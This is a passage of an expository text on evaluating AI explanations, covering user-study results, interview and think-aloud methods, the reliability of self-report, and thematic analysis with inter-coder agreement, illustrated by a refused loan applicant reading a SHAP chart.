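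All three groups then took a test of ten more cases without help. The average error was 2.52 years with actionable explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group, yet the two were similarly satisfied with the AI agent. The researchers checked this similarity with an equivalence test, which assesses whether any difference is smaller than a chosen limit, here half a point on a seven-point scale. The result was only just significant (p = 0.048).

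The results are weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that actionable explanations led to significantly better performance than in both other groups. The difference in error between the group with actionable explanations and the group with none was not significant (p = 0.073). The difference in bonus pay was significant (p = 0.036), with the bonus falling by a quarter of the maximum for each year of error and reaching zero at four years. The group with actionable explanations was already ahead during practice, with an average error of 2.95 against 3.23 for the group without explanations. The explanations may already have been helping, but without a test beforehand nobody can rule out that this group was slightly better from the start.

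Two of the three statements behind the satisfaction result were about enjoyment, one being "I enjoyed the AI agent" and the other about enjoying the collaboration. People can enjoy an agent without learning anything from it. A separate set of statements, which the researchers call explanatory power, asked more directly whether the explanations helped, for example "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better." On these, people rated actionable explanations about 0.3 standard deviations higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.091). A study with 63 people in each group would miss a real difference of that size about six times in ten. Shymanski and colleagues therefore have good evidence that people enjoyed both agents equally, but not that people were unable to tell which explanations helped.

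Participants who gave higher ratings for explanatory power tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.32), as did those who were more satisfied with the practice section (r = −0.39). Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). These correlations don't show that the ratings measure the quality of the explanations, because participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and filled in the survey afterwards. Those who did well may have rated the explanations and practice more highly because of their results.

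The same team had found a similar pattern with chess puzzles (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, 2025). One placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", and one actionable explanation was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." People who had read actionable explanations scored higher on test puzzles than those who had read placebic ones, but not significantly higher than those who had read none. Neither satisfaction nor explanatory power differed significantly. The data were much messier, and the researchers discarded 163 of 371 attempts at test puzzles as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes.

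In both experiments, the researchers expected people to be more satisfied with placebic explanations than with no explanation, but people were not, so these studies don't show that people like any explanation they are given. They do show that a researcher who had collected only satisfaction scores would have missed a real difference in what people learned. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves to teach people about pensions or chess, whereas Anna's chart is generated automatically to explain one output of a credit model.

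### Predicting an AI and deciding with one

Buçinca and colleagues tested two common shortcuts together, ratings and the proxy task of predicting what an AI will decide. They built a simulated AI that assessed whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage. It explained its decisions either by showing four photographs of plates it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

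In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw 24 plates with their true fat content and predicted the AI's verdict. The AI showed everyone similar plates for half of the questions and ingredient lists for the other half. People predicted correctly 64% of the time with either. They trusted the AI slightly more when it showed similar plates (3.55 out of 5 against 3.40), and 62% said they would prefer that version if they had to judge the fat in food. They found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding.

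In the decision experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen worked without AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with both types of explanation. This time the preference was reversed, with 63% preferring the version that listed ingredients. People also trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 against 3.44).

Their decisions did not match their preferences, because they accepted more of the AI's mistakes with ingredient lists, the explanation they trusted more. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar plates but only 48% with ingredient lists. Each question had only two possible answers, so the rest of the time they accepted the wrong recommendation. Overall accuracy hardly differed, because the AI was right about three-quarters of the time, and in those cases people did about equally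 well with both types of explanation.

These numbers need careful interpretation. The AI was wrong on six of the 24 plates, so each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each type of explanation. People without AI were right 46% of the time, no better than chance, so some of those who agreed with a wrong recommendation may have made the same mistake unaided. But the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

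People who saw explanations were more accurate than people who saw only recommendations (74% against 68%), and also rated the AI higher for trust, helpfulness and felt understanding. A researcher who relied on ratings would have correctly concluded that explanations helped, but would have been wrong about which type did more to protect people from the AI's errors.

To find out why preferences and performance differed, Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 more people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while doing the decision task. Eight preferred the similar plates, and ten found them easier to understand. Their answers resembled those from the prediction experiment, even though they were doing the decision task. In the online decision experiment, 37% of people preferred the similar plates. If that were the true rate, eight or more people out of 11 would prefer them only about 2% of the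 time.

The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people study them more closely. That is plausible, but graduate students in a laboratory also differ from paid workers online, and the study's design cannot separate the two causes. The sessions contradicted the decision experiment on another point. Many participants said that similar plates made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with the AI's errors more often when they saw similar plates. Some had not noticed that the main photograph showed different food from the other four.

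Other researchers have found that either satisfaction or comprehension can improve without the other. Domnich and colleagues cite one study in which counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust without improving people's predictions, and another in which they improved comprehension without reliably increasing confidence or trust.

### What happens to felt understanding after a test

People's ratings of their own understanding are also unstable. Psychologists have known since 2002 about the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how a complicated device works until they have to explain it. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read SHAP explanations.

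Participants played private lenders on an imaginary lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Red shading marked facts that raised the estimate, and blue shading marked facts that lowered it. Participants could load more requests or invent their own to see how the model would respond. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 did so online alone. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing which features mattered more than others and 7 meant knowing exactly how much each value counted and how the features interacted.

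| When people rated their understanding | Online alone | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the model's outputs only | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing an account of the model | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but the test results lowered them again, and the online group ended with lower ratings than it started with. That group answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the moderated group 2.85, compared with about 1.86 expected from guessing. The explanations taught people something, but far less than a rating of 4.75 suggests.

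The online participants lowered their ratings only when they saw how many questions they had got wrong, not while they were struggling with them, so part of the fall may be a reaction to a disappointing mark. The test was also strict, because six questions required people to choose one of five ranges of risk, and the range next to the right one counted as wrong. The study had no group that rated itself repeatedly without taking a test, so it is unclear how far ratings drift on their own.

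The moderated group's ratings fell significantly once people had to write down how the model worked. The online group did the same exercise but spent less time on it, and its ratings hardly changed. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining a model to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people who are willing to make the effort. A bank's score for felt understanding therefore depends partly on when it asks. If Anna rates her understanding right after reading the chart, the bank will probably get a higher number than if it first asks her to explain the chart.

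### Why scores may not be enough

All these experiments show that one quantitative measure can be a poor substitute for another, but they don't settle whether researchers also need people's own words. The argument that researchers do need them has three premises.

Fixed questions let people report only what the researcher thought to ask about. The satisfaction scale no longer includes its one statement about irrelevant details, so people who receive far too much information can't say so directly. If the bank sent Anna all 400 decision trees of a large loan model, she could honestly give "sufficient detail" the highest mark. The scale also has no statement that covers the objection of the participant in the study by Binns and colleagues who found the weight given to existing debts disproportionate. Tests are less prone to this problem because a wrong answer reveals confusion even if nobody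 foresaw its cause, but the researcher still chooses the questions. In the food study, the two types of explanation led to identical scores on the prediction task, although they had different effects on people's decisions.

A score also does not show why a person gave it. In the data Domnich and colleagues analysed, low satisfaction was more common both when people found an explanation too simple and when they found it too complex. Behaviour can also have several causes. People who accepted a wrong recommendation about a plate of food may have ignored the ingredient list, misread it, or already believed the same thing. Buçinca and colleagues suspect people skipped the lists to save effort, but they measured mental effort only in the prediction experiment.

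An experiment can identify some reasons without asking anyone. Two of the groups in the pension study differed only in the content of their explanations, so the content is probably why one group made smaller errors. But researchers can only vary causes they have already thought of, so experiments have much the same limitation as fixed questions.

The reason for a user's score matters when judging whether an explanation is useful. Suppose Anna rates her explanation 2 out of 5. If she does not know what "−9" means, the bank should rewrite the explanation. If she understands it but thinks that eight years in the same job should count for more, the explanation has worked, because it has given her grounds to contest the decision. Rewriting it to raise her score might take those grounds away.

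This premise does not hold for every purpose. If the bank has two finished explanations and a good test of whether applicants find errors in their files, it can pick the better one without knowing why it is better. It needs the reasons when both explanations do badly, or when it wants to improve one or know whether the result will hold for different people. The argument therefore shows only that numbers are not enough for working out what to change, or for noticing a problem that nobody thought to measure.

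The experiments described here can also be read as a case for objective measures rather than interviews, because in each one an objective measure exposed the weakness of a rating. Shymanski and colleagues recommend adding performance measures to satisfaction surveys, and Buçinca and colleagues recommend testing people on real decisions. Neither team recommends interviews as the remedy. Interviews also rely on self-report, and a person who enjoyed a placebic explanation would probably tell an interviewer so. The think-aloud sessions about food even suggested different preferences from those people showed when they worked in silence.

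This reply is right that nobody should conclude an explanation works because people in interviews say it does. None of these studies shows that an interviewer would have caught the placebic explanations. But the reply overlooks that an interviewer can do more than ask people what they think of an explanation. She can also ask Anna what the chart means and compare the answer with the model. If Anna says the bank took nine points off for her income because it was below some legal minimum, she has misunderstood the reason for the deduction, however satisfied she feels. Hoffman and colleagues describe a way to score such answers by breaking an expert's account into separate claims and counting how many appear in the user's. The researcher gets a test result and can also see what the person got wrong.

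Better objective tests also depend on choosing the right task. The food study had a clear one, because each plate had a known fat content. The bank would have to choose between testing whether refused applicants can predict the model's next decision, spot an error in their file, or decide if an appeal is worth the trouble. An explanation that helps with one task may not help with the others. If the bank has never asked people like Anna what they tried to do after a refusal, it will have to guess which test to run.

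## What people's own words are evidence of

The bank can ask Anna what she tried to do after it refused her, but her answers will be better evidence of some things than of others. She knows whether she rang the bank, though she may be wrong about what made her ring. Explaining the chart to an interviewer may also help her understand it better than she did when she read it alone at home.

### Forms of interview and observation

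In a structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same questions in the same order. This suits a bank that already knows which mistakes to look for and wants to compare how often people make them when shown a chart and when shown a counterfactual. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer starts with a topic, such as what happened after the bank refused the application, and follows the participant's lead. This works better when the bank does not yet know what applicants want an explanation for.

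Most interviews in qualitative research are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer prepares questions but can depart from them. Johs and colleagues consider this form useful for researchers who are unfamiliar with a subject or a group of users. Most engineers who build explanations for loan applicants are probably in that position.

A focus group usually has four to ten members and lasts no more than two hours. Participants react to each other, so the method suits questions about shared expectations, such as whether applicants think a bank should count a single late payment at all. It is a poor way to test comprehension, because once one member has explained the chart correctly, nobody can tell which of the others would have understood it on their own.

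Observing people at work can show what they do with an explanation under ordinary conditions, such as whether a loan officer opens it before or after making up her mind. It doesn't reveal what she is thinking, so researchers use think-aloud sessions for that. In a concurrent session, people voice their thoughts during the task, which can show the exact line of the letter where Anna gets lost. In a retrospective session, they do the task in silence and report their thoughts afterwards. Retrospective sessions suit tasks that talking would disrupt, such as a loan officer's meeting with a customer.

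According to *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols*, participants should practise before a concurrent session, and the researcher should remind them to keep talking when they fall silent. A long silence is ambiguous because people stop talking both when a task is very demanding and when they can do it automatically.

### An interview guide for the refused loan

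Suppose Anna and an interviewer have her SHAP chart in front of them. A semi-structured guide might include these questions:

| Purpose | Question |
|---|---|
| Neutral opening | "What went through your mind when you read this page?" |
| Explaining back | "Could you explain this chart to me as if I had never seen one?" |
| Probe | "You said the bank took nine off for your income. What did it take the nine off from?" |
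| Leading question, to avoid | "Did the chart help you see why the bank refused you?" |
| Corrected version | "What do you think led to the refusal?" Then: "What makes you think so?" |

The opening lets Anna say that she is angry about the late payment, or that she never looked at the chart. The request to explain it back has right and wrong answers. A good answer would be that the model gives the average applicant a 70% chance of repaying, and that Anna's income lowers her own figure by nine percentage points. The probe repeats her words, so it doesn't give her the answer.

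Anna can infer from the leading question that the chart is supposed to help, and she can say yes without having read it. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, compare three ways to find out whether someone solving a puzzle aimed for a particular intermediate step. A researcher could ask "Did you use X?", ask whether there were any intermediate steps and which, or wait to see if the person mentions X unprompted. All three can yield the same information, but each gives stronger evidence than the one before, because anyone can say yes to the direct question without remembering anything.

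They also observe that no researcher would ask people to raise a hand when they had solved a problem without also wanting to hear the solution. Similarly, a questionnaire item such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" records only whether people say they understand, without their account of how the AI made it.

Interviewers can also push too hard. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which patterns signalled whether a boy would win on a wheel of fortune. The boy learned to predict the result but said he did not know how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that did not fit the patterns. If Anna says she doesn't know what the base value is and the interviewer keeps asking, she will probably give an answer anyway, so the notes should record her first reply.

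### Which thoughts people can report

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists distrusted what people said about their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon argued that such reports are data like any other, as long as researchers have a theory of how people produce them. They proposed that people can report what they are paying attention to, which they hold in a short-term memory with room for only a few items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report reaching 315 on the way, but not how they recalled that 7 times 5 is 35.

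The theory distinguishes three levels of report by how much extra work the speaker has to do:

- **Level 1:** The thought is already in words and the person says it aloud. Anna mutters, "Late payment, minus eight."
- **Level 2:** The thought is an image or an impression, and the person has to put it into words. Anna says that the bar for income is the longest.
- **Level 3:** The person has to select, infer or explain. Anna answers the question "Why are you looking at that bar?"

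Ericsson and Simon predicted that Level 1 reports would leave thinking unchanged and that Level 2 reports might slow it without changing its course. Level 3 reports could change that course, because people have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

The experiments they reviewed mostly fit these predictions. In Karpf's experiment, people had to work out which feature of pairs of letters, such as size or colour, determined the right answer. The 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith, by contrast, asked people to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Those people needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, people who stated their reasons silently to themselves improved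 just as much, so the benefit came from looking for reasons rather than speaking.

Even a good think-aloud record is incomplete. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that such a record is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If Anna never mentions the 70% average, the interviewer has to ask whether she missed it or read it and moved on.

### Why people misjudge causes

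In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people are often wrong about what influenced them. In one study, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, chose the best and explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody mentioned its position. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

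People also report influences that did not exist. Students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55% of them later said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched without the noise.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about a cause often judge which one would be plausible instead of consulting their memory. Noise seems a good reason to dislike a film, while a stocking's position seems an absurd reason to prefer it. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows gave participants a job application, varying five facts about the applicant, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants rated her on several qualities and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such facts would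 affect their own ratings.

Participants' accounts closely matched the real effects on ratings of intelligence (r = 0.94), but so did the guesses (r = 0.98). Participants' accounts did not match the real effects on ratings of how much they liked her (r = −0.31), and the guesses were wrong in much the same way. Each correlation is imprecise because it is calculated from averages for only five facts, and averages can hide individuals who knew very well what had swayed them.

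Ericsson and Simon replied that most of the studies in the review had asked for information that participants had never had in memory. For example, someone who took part in only one version of an experiment cannot remember how they would have behaved in the other. Many of the questions also came too late or suggested an answer. The two papers agree more than they seem to, since Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

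More recent evidence suggests that people know more about how they make choices than earlier work implied. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes or real films. The options differed in nine attributes, such as the size of a home and the traffic nearby. People then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these answers with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44.

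These people reported their weights more accurately than other participants who saw all their choices and could earn a bonus for working out the weights, which suggests they were not simply inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. About half of the people in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Individuals' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and their ratings of their own self-insight did not predict it, so an interviewer can't find the reliable participants by asking how well they know themselves.

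The two sets of findings are compatible. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of sensible attributes and, at least in the studies of homes, told them beforehand to notice how they were choosing. The shoppers had no reason to think about position. A loan officer who has just judged 100 applications may therefore be able to say fairly accurately how much weight she gave to income and late payments, but she may not know how the AI's chart affected her.

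### A misread chart and a claimed cause

If Anna says that the bank took 9% off her salary, her words are direct evidence that she has misunderstood the chart, because she can report her reading without knowing how she arrived at it. She might have misspoken, but a follow-up question can settle that. A correct answer is slightly weaker evidence of understanding, since she may be repeating the chart's wording. The interviewer can check by asking what the chart would show if she earned more.

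When a loan officer says "I followed the AI because of the chart," she implies that she would, or might, have decided differently without it. She can't remember that other decision, because she never made it. People also consider a chart full of numbers a good reason, so she might say the same thing even if it had made no difference. To find out what the chart changed, researchers have to show it to a randomly chosen group of officers and compare their decisions with those of officers who didn't see it.

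Her explanation is still worth recording. It shows how she would justify the decision to a customer or a manager, and it gives researchers a hypothesis to test. Other remarks have the same mixture of strengths and weaknesses:

| What a participant says | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| "They took 9% off my salary." | A misunderstanding of the chart | What caused the misunderstanding |
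| "I'm looking at the late payment now." | What she is attending to | How much it will affect her decision |
| "I followed the AI because of the chart." | How she justifies her decision | What the chart changed |
| "I'd have appealed if I'd seen this earlier." | What she now thinks of the chart | What she would have done |

### How asking changes the answer

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) call a method reactive if talking changes the thinking that researchers want to study. The largest body of evidence on this is a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best. According to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, it found that people who only voiced their current thoughts performed no differently from people who worked in silence, while people who had to supply something extra, such as an explanation of their thinking, performed better. Ericsson and Simon had predicted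 this three decades earlier.

But an average near zero can hide effects in particular tasks. Russo and colleagues tested four dissimilar tasks and found that thinking aloud changed people's accuracy in two of them, simple addition and a choice between gambles. They concluded that researchers should check each task instead of relying on the theory. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, reported that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Reading a bar chart is also a visual task, so the average may not apply when a team tests explanations on older applicants.

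Thinking aloud also takes effort. The research firm MeasuringU found that people spend about 20% longer on tasks when they think aloud. Its *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* reports on four online studies that randomly assigned 314 people to think aloud or only share their screens. Half of those asked to think aloud dropped out, compared with 19% of the others. The people who remain may be more talkative or patient than the average applicant, and they may read a chart more carefully.

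Asking for explanations has a stronger effect because people learn by explaining, which is known as the self-explanation effect. In 1994, the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues asked 14 schoolchildren to explain each line of a text about the human circulatory system to themselves as they read, while 10 others read the text twice. The children who explained learned more, and among them, those who produced the most explanations understood the text best.

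Asking people to explain the chart back is the best way in the guide above to find misunderstandings, but it may also remove some of them. If Anna takes a comprehension test after the interview, her score will probably be too high to represent applicants who only glanced at the letter. Buçinca and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their think-aloud sessions about food.

Finally, participants react to the interviewer. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, warns that doctors who think aloud while a researcher listens on the telephone may give answers that make them look good. In a Tower of Hanoi experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people did better on the practice puzzle when the experimenter was in the room, whether or not they had been told to give reasons.

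Participants do not always say what a researcher hopes to hear. The psychologist Elliot Aronson told Nisbett and Wilson that when he explained his theory to participants, they typically found it plausible and thought it applied to many people, but not to themselves. Still, criticising a chart to a stranger is easier than criticising it to the person who designed it. The pressure to be positive is greater when the interviewer has authority over the participant, as in the study by Bobek and colleagues, where teachers interviewed their own students.

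### Checks on what people say

The standard check for reactivity is a silent control group, which does the same task without talking. If both groups make similar decisions and mistakes, the talking probably did little harm. Researchers have to assign people to the two groups at random. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* reports that trainee teachers who thought aloud got 58% of the shared questions right, against 54% for trainees in a separate study who did not. The difference was not significant, but the two sets of trainees may have differed from the start, which could have hidden an effect. A dozen interviews are also too few to rule out a moderate effect, so a team that interviews 12 applicants would do better to run a larger silent group online as well.

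Researchers can also check people's accounts against records of their behaviour. Software can log how long Anna keeps the chart open, whether she scrolls down to the base value and whether she clicks on "appeal". Where the log contradicts her account of what she did, the log is more believable. But it cannot show how she understood the chart, so researchers still need her words to interpret the log. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* makes the same point about eye movements, which show where a reader looked but not whether she was summarising or comparing.

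Questioning people after a task does not disturb the task, as long as they do not know in advance what the researcher will ask, but they may forget what they were thinking. Russo and colleagues found substantial forgetting or invention in retrospective reports on all four of their tasks. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who talked during a decision produced more material, and more insight into its steps, than people who reported afterwards. Ericsson and Simon recommend asking immediately, and asking about one particular case instead of how the person generally does such things. They also cite evidence that people censor themselves more in writing than in speech. This is a drawback for most of the studies reviewed by Johs and colleagues, which relied on typed answers.

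The order of tasks in a session can prevent some of these problems. Anna could first read the letter in silence, decide whether to appeal and answer a few test questions, while software records what she does. The interviewer could then replay the recording and ask what she was thinking at each point, and only afterwards ask her to explain the chart. She would then have made her decision and taken the test before anyone gave her a reason to study the chart more closely than she would at home.

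## How thematic analysis turns transcripts into findings

A dozen interviews with refused applicants would give the bank a few hundred pages of transcript, which it would still need to analyse to produce findings. Most qualitative researchers do this by thematic analysis. The best-known version comes from the psychologists Braun and Clarke, whose 2006 paper *Using thematic analysis in psychology* divides the work into six phases. They later renamed the phases in *Everything changes… well some things do*, partly because "searching for themes" had led readers to think of themes as objects already present in the data. They also stress that analysts go back and forth between phases instead of finishing one before starting the next.

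### Six phases with six refused applicants

The quotations in this table are invented. The bank refused six people, and each has read a SHAP chart of their own case. The research question is what they try to do with the chart.

| Applicant | Passage from the transcript (invented) | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | "Minus eight for one late payment. I was in hospital that week. Where do I tell them that?" | Late payment had a cause; looks for a way to reply |
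| Ben | "That's my old salary. I've had a rise since, but who do I send the payslip to?" | Data out of date; looks for a way to reply |
| Carla | "I get it, I earn too little. I'd like to ask whoever decided what's enough." | Accepts the reason; questions the standard |
| David | "They took six per cent off my wages. Is that even legal?" | Reads points as money |
| Ella | "Red was bad, blue was good. I didn't bother with the numbers." | Reads colours only |
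| Farid | "One of those debts wasn't mine. I rang the branch and they fixed it." | Finds an error; replies by phone |

In the first phase, familiarisation, the researchers read every transcript at least once before coding anything. They also check each transcript against the recording, because small slips can change the meaning. Braun and Clarke borrow an example in which a typist turns "I hate it, you know. I do" into "I hate it. You know I do" by moving a full stop. By the end of this phase, the team might have noted that several applicants ask questions and that the chart contains none of the answers.

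In the second phase, the researchers code the transcripts. A passage can have several codes, and they keep some of the surrounding talk with it for context. Ben's question about the payslip, for example, makes little sense without his remark about the old salary. The researchers code everything that might matter, including accounts that differ from most of the others, such as that of Farid, the only one who found a way to reply.

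Next the team sorts the codes into candidate themes. "Confusing numbers" includes David and Ella, and "Nowhere to reply" includes Anna, Ben and Carla. Farid goes into a temporary "miscellaneous" pile, which Braun and Clarke consider acceptable at this stage.

In the fourth phase, the team reviews the candidate themes by rereading all the passages under each one and then going back to the full transcripts. Passages within a theme should belong together, and the themes should differ clearly from each other. "Confusing numbers" fails this test. David read a number and misunderstood it, while Ella understood the colours and never looked at the numbers, so the two passages have little in common except the chart. The team drops the theme for this reason, not because it includes only two people. Braun and Clarke set no minimum, and in Clarke's own study of 26 television talk shows, key themes appeared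 in as few as two shows and as many as 22. The team also keeps a note of David's mistake, which the bank should fix regardless of how many applicants made it.

The team keeps the theme "Nowhere to reply" but revises it to fit Farid's account. He did reply, so applicants must have some way to do so. On rereading, the team sees that Farid wanted the same thing as Anna and Ben and happened to think of ringing the branch. All four applicants treat the chart as the bank's half of an argument and want to give their own half.

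In the fifth phase, the team names the theme "The bank's side of the argument" and defines it in a sentence or two: applicants read the chart as a case against them that they are entitled to answer, and whether they answer depends on their own initiative. If the researchers couldn't define it that briefly, they would probably have two themes or no theme at all.

In the last phase, writing up, the theme has to support a claim. Here the claim is that four of the six applicants found something in the chart that they wanted to correct, explain or dispute, but only one described doing so. The other three had no trouble with their numbers, so the bank would do better to print next to the chart how an applicant can respond to it than to simplify the numbers.

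### When a theme is only a topic

A code labels a feature of one passage, while a theme connects many passages and helps to answer the research question. For example, an analyst might group the seemingly unrelated codes "late payment had a cause" and "data out of date" under one theme after noticing that both speakers want to answer back.

Researchers often publish topic summaries instead of themes. Braun and Clarke use "topic summary" for a group of passages that share a subject but no meaning. The team could have written one headed "Problems with the chart" and put almost everything in it: the missing contact details, the old salary, the misread points, the ignored numbers. In Braun and Clarke's example, "Barriers to clothing shopping" for disabled people would list steps, crowded rails and missing toilets. A theme would use much of the same material to make a point about ableism in the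 built environment.

*Exploring Participants' Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods* describes a quick test from Braun and Clarke for telling themes from topic summaries. If the researchers could have named a theme before the analysis, for instance because it matches an interview question, it is a topic summary. "Ease of use" is one example. An engineer who wants a list of faults to repair may prefer topic summaries, but they become a problem when researchers present them as interpretations of what people meant.

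Braun and Clarke object to the common phrase that themes "emerged" from the data, because the connecting idea comes from the analyst. Another team might have connected the same six passages differently, perhaps around blame. Some groupings are still better than others. For example, it would be wrong to group all six applicants under a wish to dispute the decision, because Ella shows no sign of wanting to.

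### Where codes come from and how deep they go

The team in the example coded inductively, drawing its codes from the transcripts. In deductive coding, researchers start from a theory or an existing list. If the team had started from Miller's finding that people's why-questions are contrastive, it would have looked for applicants who compared themselves with somebody who got a loan, found none in these six passages, and perhaps missed the theme. With other applicants, the same approach might show which comparison the explanation should address. The two approaches differ in degree, since every researcher reads transcripts with some expectations. A team that has been thinking about appeals, for example, will notice Anna's question sooner than one that hasn't.

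Codes can also capture either what people say, which Braun and Clarke call semantic meaning, or what people seem to assume, which they call latent meaning. "Questions the standard" is a semantic code for Carla's remark. A latent code might be "assumes that a person set the bar for income". If Carla does assume this, she is mistaken, because the model learned from old loans how much income should count. The latent code is more useful to a designer but less certain, because Carla never said it. The interviewer could have checked by asking who she thought had set the bar.

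Content analysis and grounded theory can look similar to thematic analysis. Content analysis usually sorts material into categories and counts them, which suits a bank that wants to know how many of its 2,000 complaint letters mention income. Grounded theory uses coding to build a theory, such as an account of how refused applicants come to appeal or give up. Braun and Clarke observe that many researchers borrow its coding procedures without producing a theory, a practice they call grounded theory "lite". They suggest that these researchers call their work thematic analysis, which doesn't require a theory.

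### Three schools and their dispute over agreement

Researchers who use thematic analysis disagree about what a theme is. Braun and Clarke (2024), in *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, sort these researchers into three schools.

Researchers in the coding reliability school treat themes as patterns in the data that a careful analyst can identify accurately. They write a codebook, which lists each code with a definition and often an example, and two or more people apply it separately. The researchers then measure inter-coder agreement, the extent to which the coders assigned the same codes. *Using a Blended Approach to Thematic Analysis* describes the purpose as minimising subjectivity and individual bias.

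The codebook school also uses a structured list of codes, but mainly to organise the material, and it doesn't rely on agreement between coders to prove quality. Its best-known forms are framework analysis, from applied policy research, and template analysis, from psychology.

Braun and Clarke's own approach is reflexive thematic analysis. Researchers using it have no fixed codebook and may work alone. They revise their codes as they read and develop themes late in the process. They treat their own background and judgement as a resource, provided they examine how these shape the analysis. A former loan officer would read Anna's transcript differently from someone who was once refused a loan, and each should tell readers about that background.

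If one researcher codes Anna's question as "looks for a way to reply" and another hears only annoyance, the number of applicants who wanted to reply depends on who did the coding. Readers of the finished paper can't go through several hundred pages of transcripts to settle the matter, but a measure of agreement at least shows them whether two people understand the code the same way.

Critics reply that two coders may agree because they trained together, and so make the same mistakes. They also argue that codes that are easy to agree on tend to be shallow. Anyone can see that Carla mentions her income, but not everyone will agree about what she assumes. And if a theme is an interpretation, they argue, there is no correct coding for two people to converge on.

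Both sides are partly right, because papers make different kinds of claims. If a paper reports how often people complained, or compares two groups, it needs evidence that its measurements are consistent. A paper that interprets what people said can be persuasive without that evidence, as long as it quotes them enough for readers to try other interpretations. Many papers do both, and their counts still need evidence of consistency.

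### How to calculate agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of passages on which two coders made the same choice. Its weakness is that coders can agree by luck, above all when a code is rare and both of them mostly leave it out. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, and pₑ is the proportion expected if each coder had assigned the code at random, but as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

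Suppose two researchers go through 100 passages and decide whether each deserves the code "looks for a way to reply" (invented figures):

| | B uses the code | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A uses the code** | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| **A does not** | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 22 + 62 = 84 of 100 passages, so pₒ is 0.84. Each uses the code 30% of the time. By chance, both would use it on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of passages and both would omit it on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.62.

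With a rarer code, each researcher might mark only ten of the 100 passages. If both mark the same two passages and neither marks 82 others, they still agree on 84, but chance alone would produce agreement on 82, so kappa drops to 0.11. The 84% agreement does not show that when one researcher used the code, the other usually did not.

Kappa in this form compares exactly two coders who have both coded every passage. Krippendorff's alpha also works for three or more coders, for passages that some of them skipped, and for ordered codes such as negative, neutral and positive, where confusing the two extremes should count as a worse error than confusing neighbours. Its formula starts from disagreement:

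α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated from all the coders' pooled choices. For the table above, alpha is also 0.62. An alpha of 0.67 means that the coders disagreed about a third as often as chance would predict. Krippendorff considered roughly that value the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions, and preferred 0.80.

### Agreement of 83.5%

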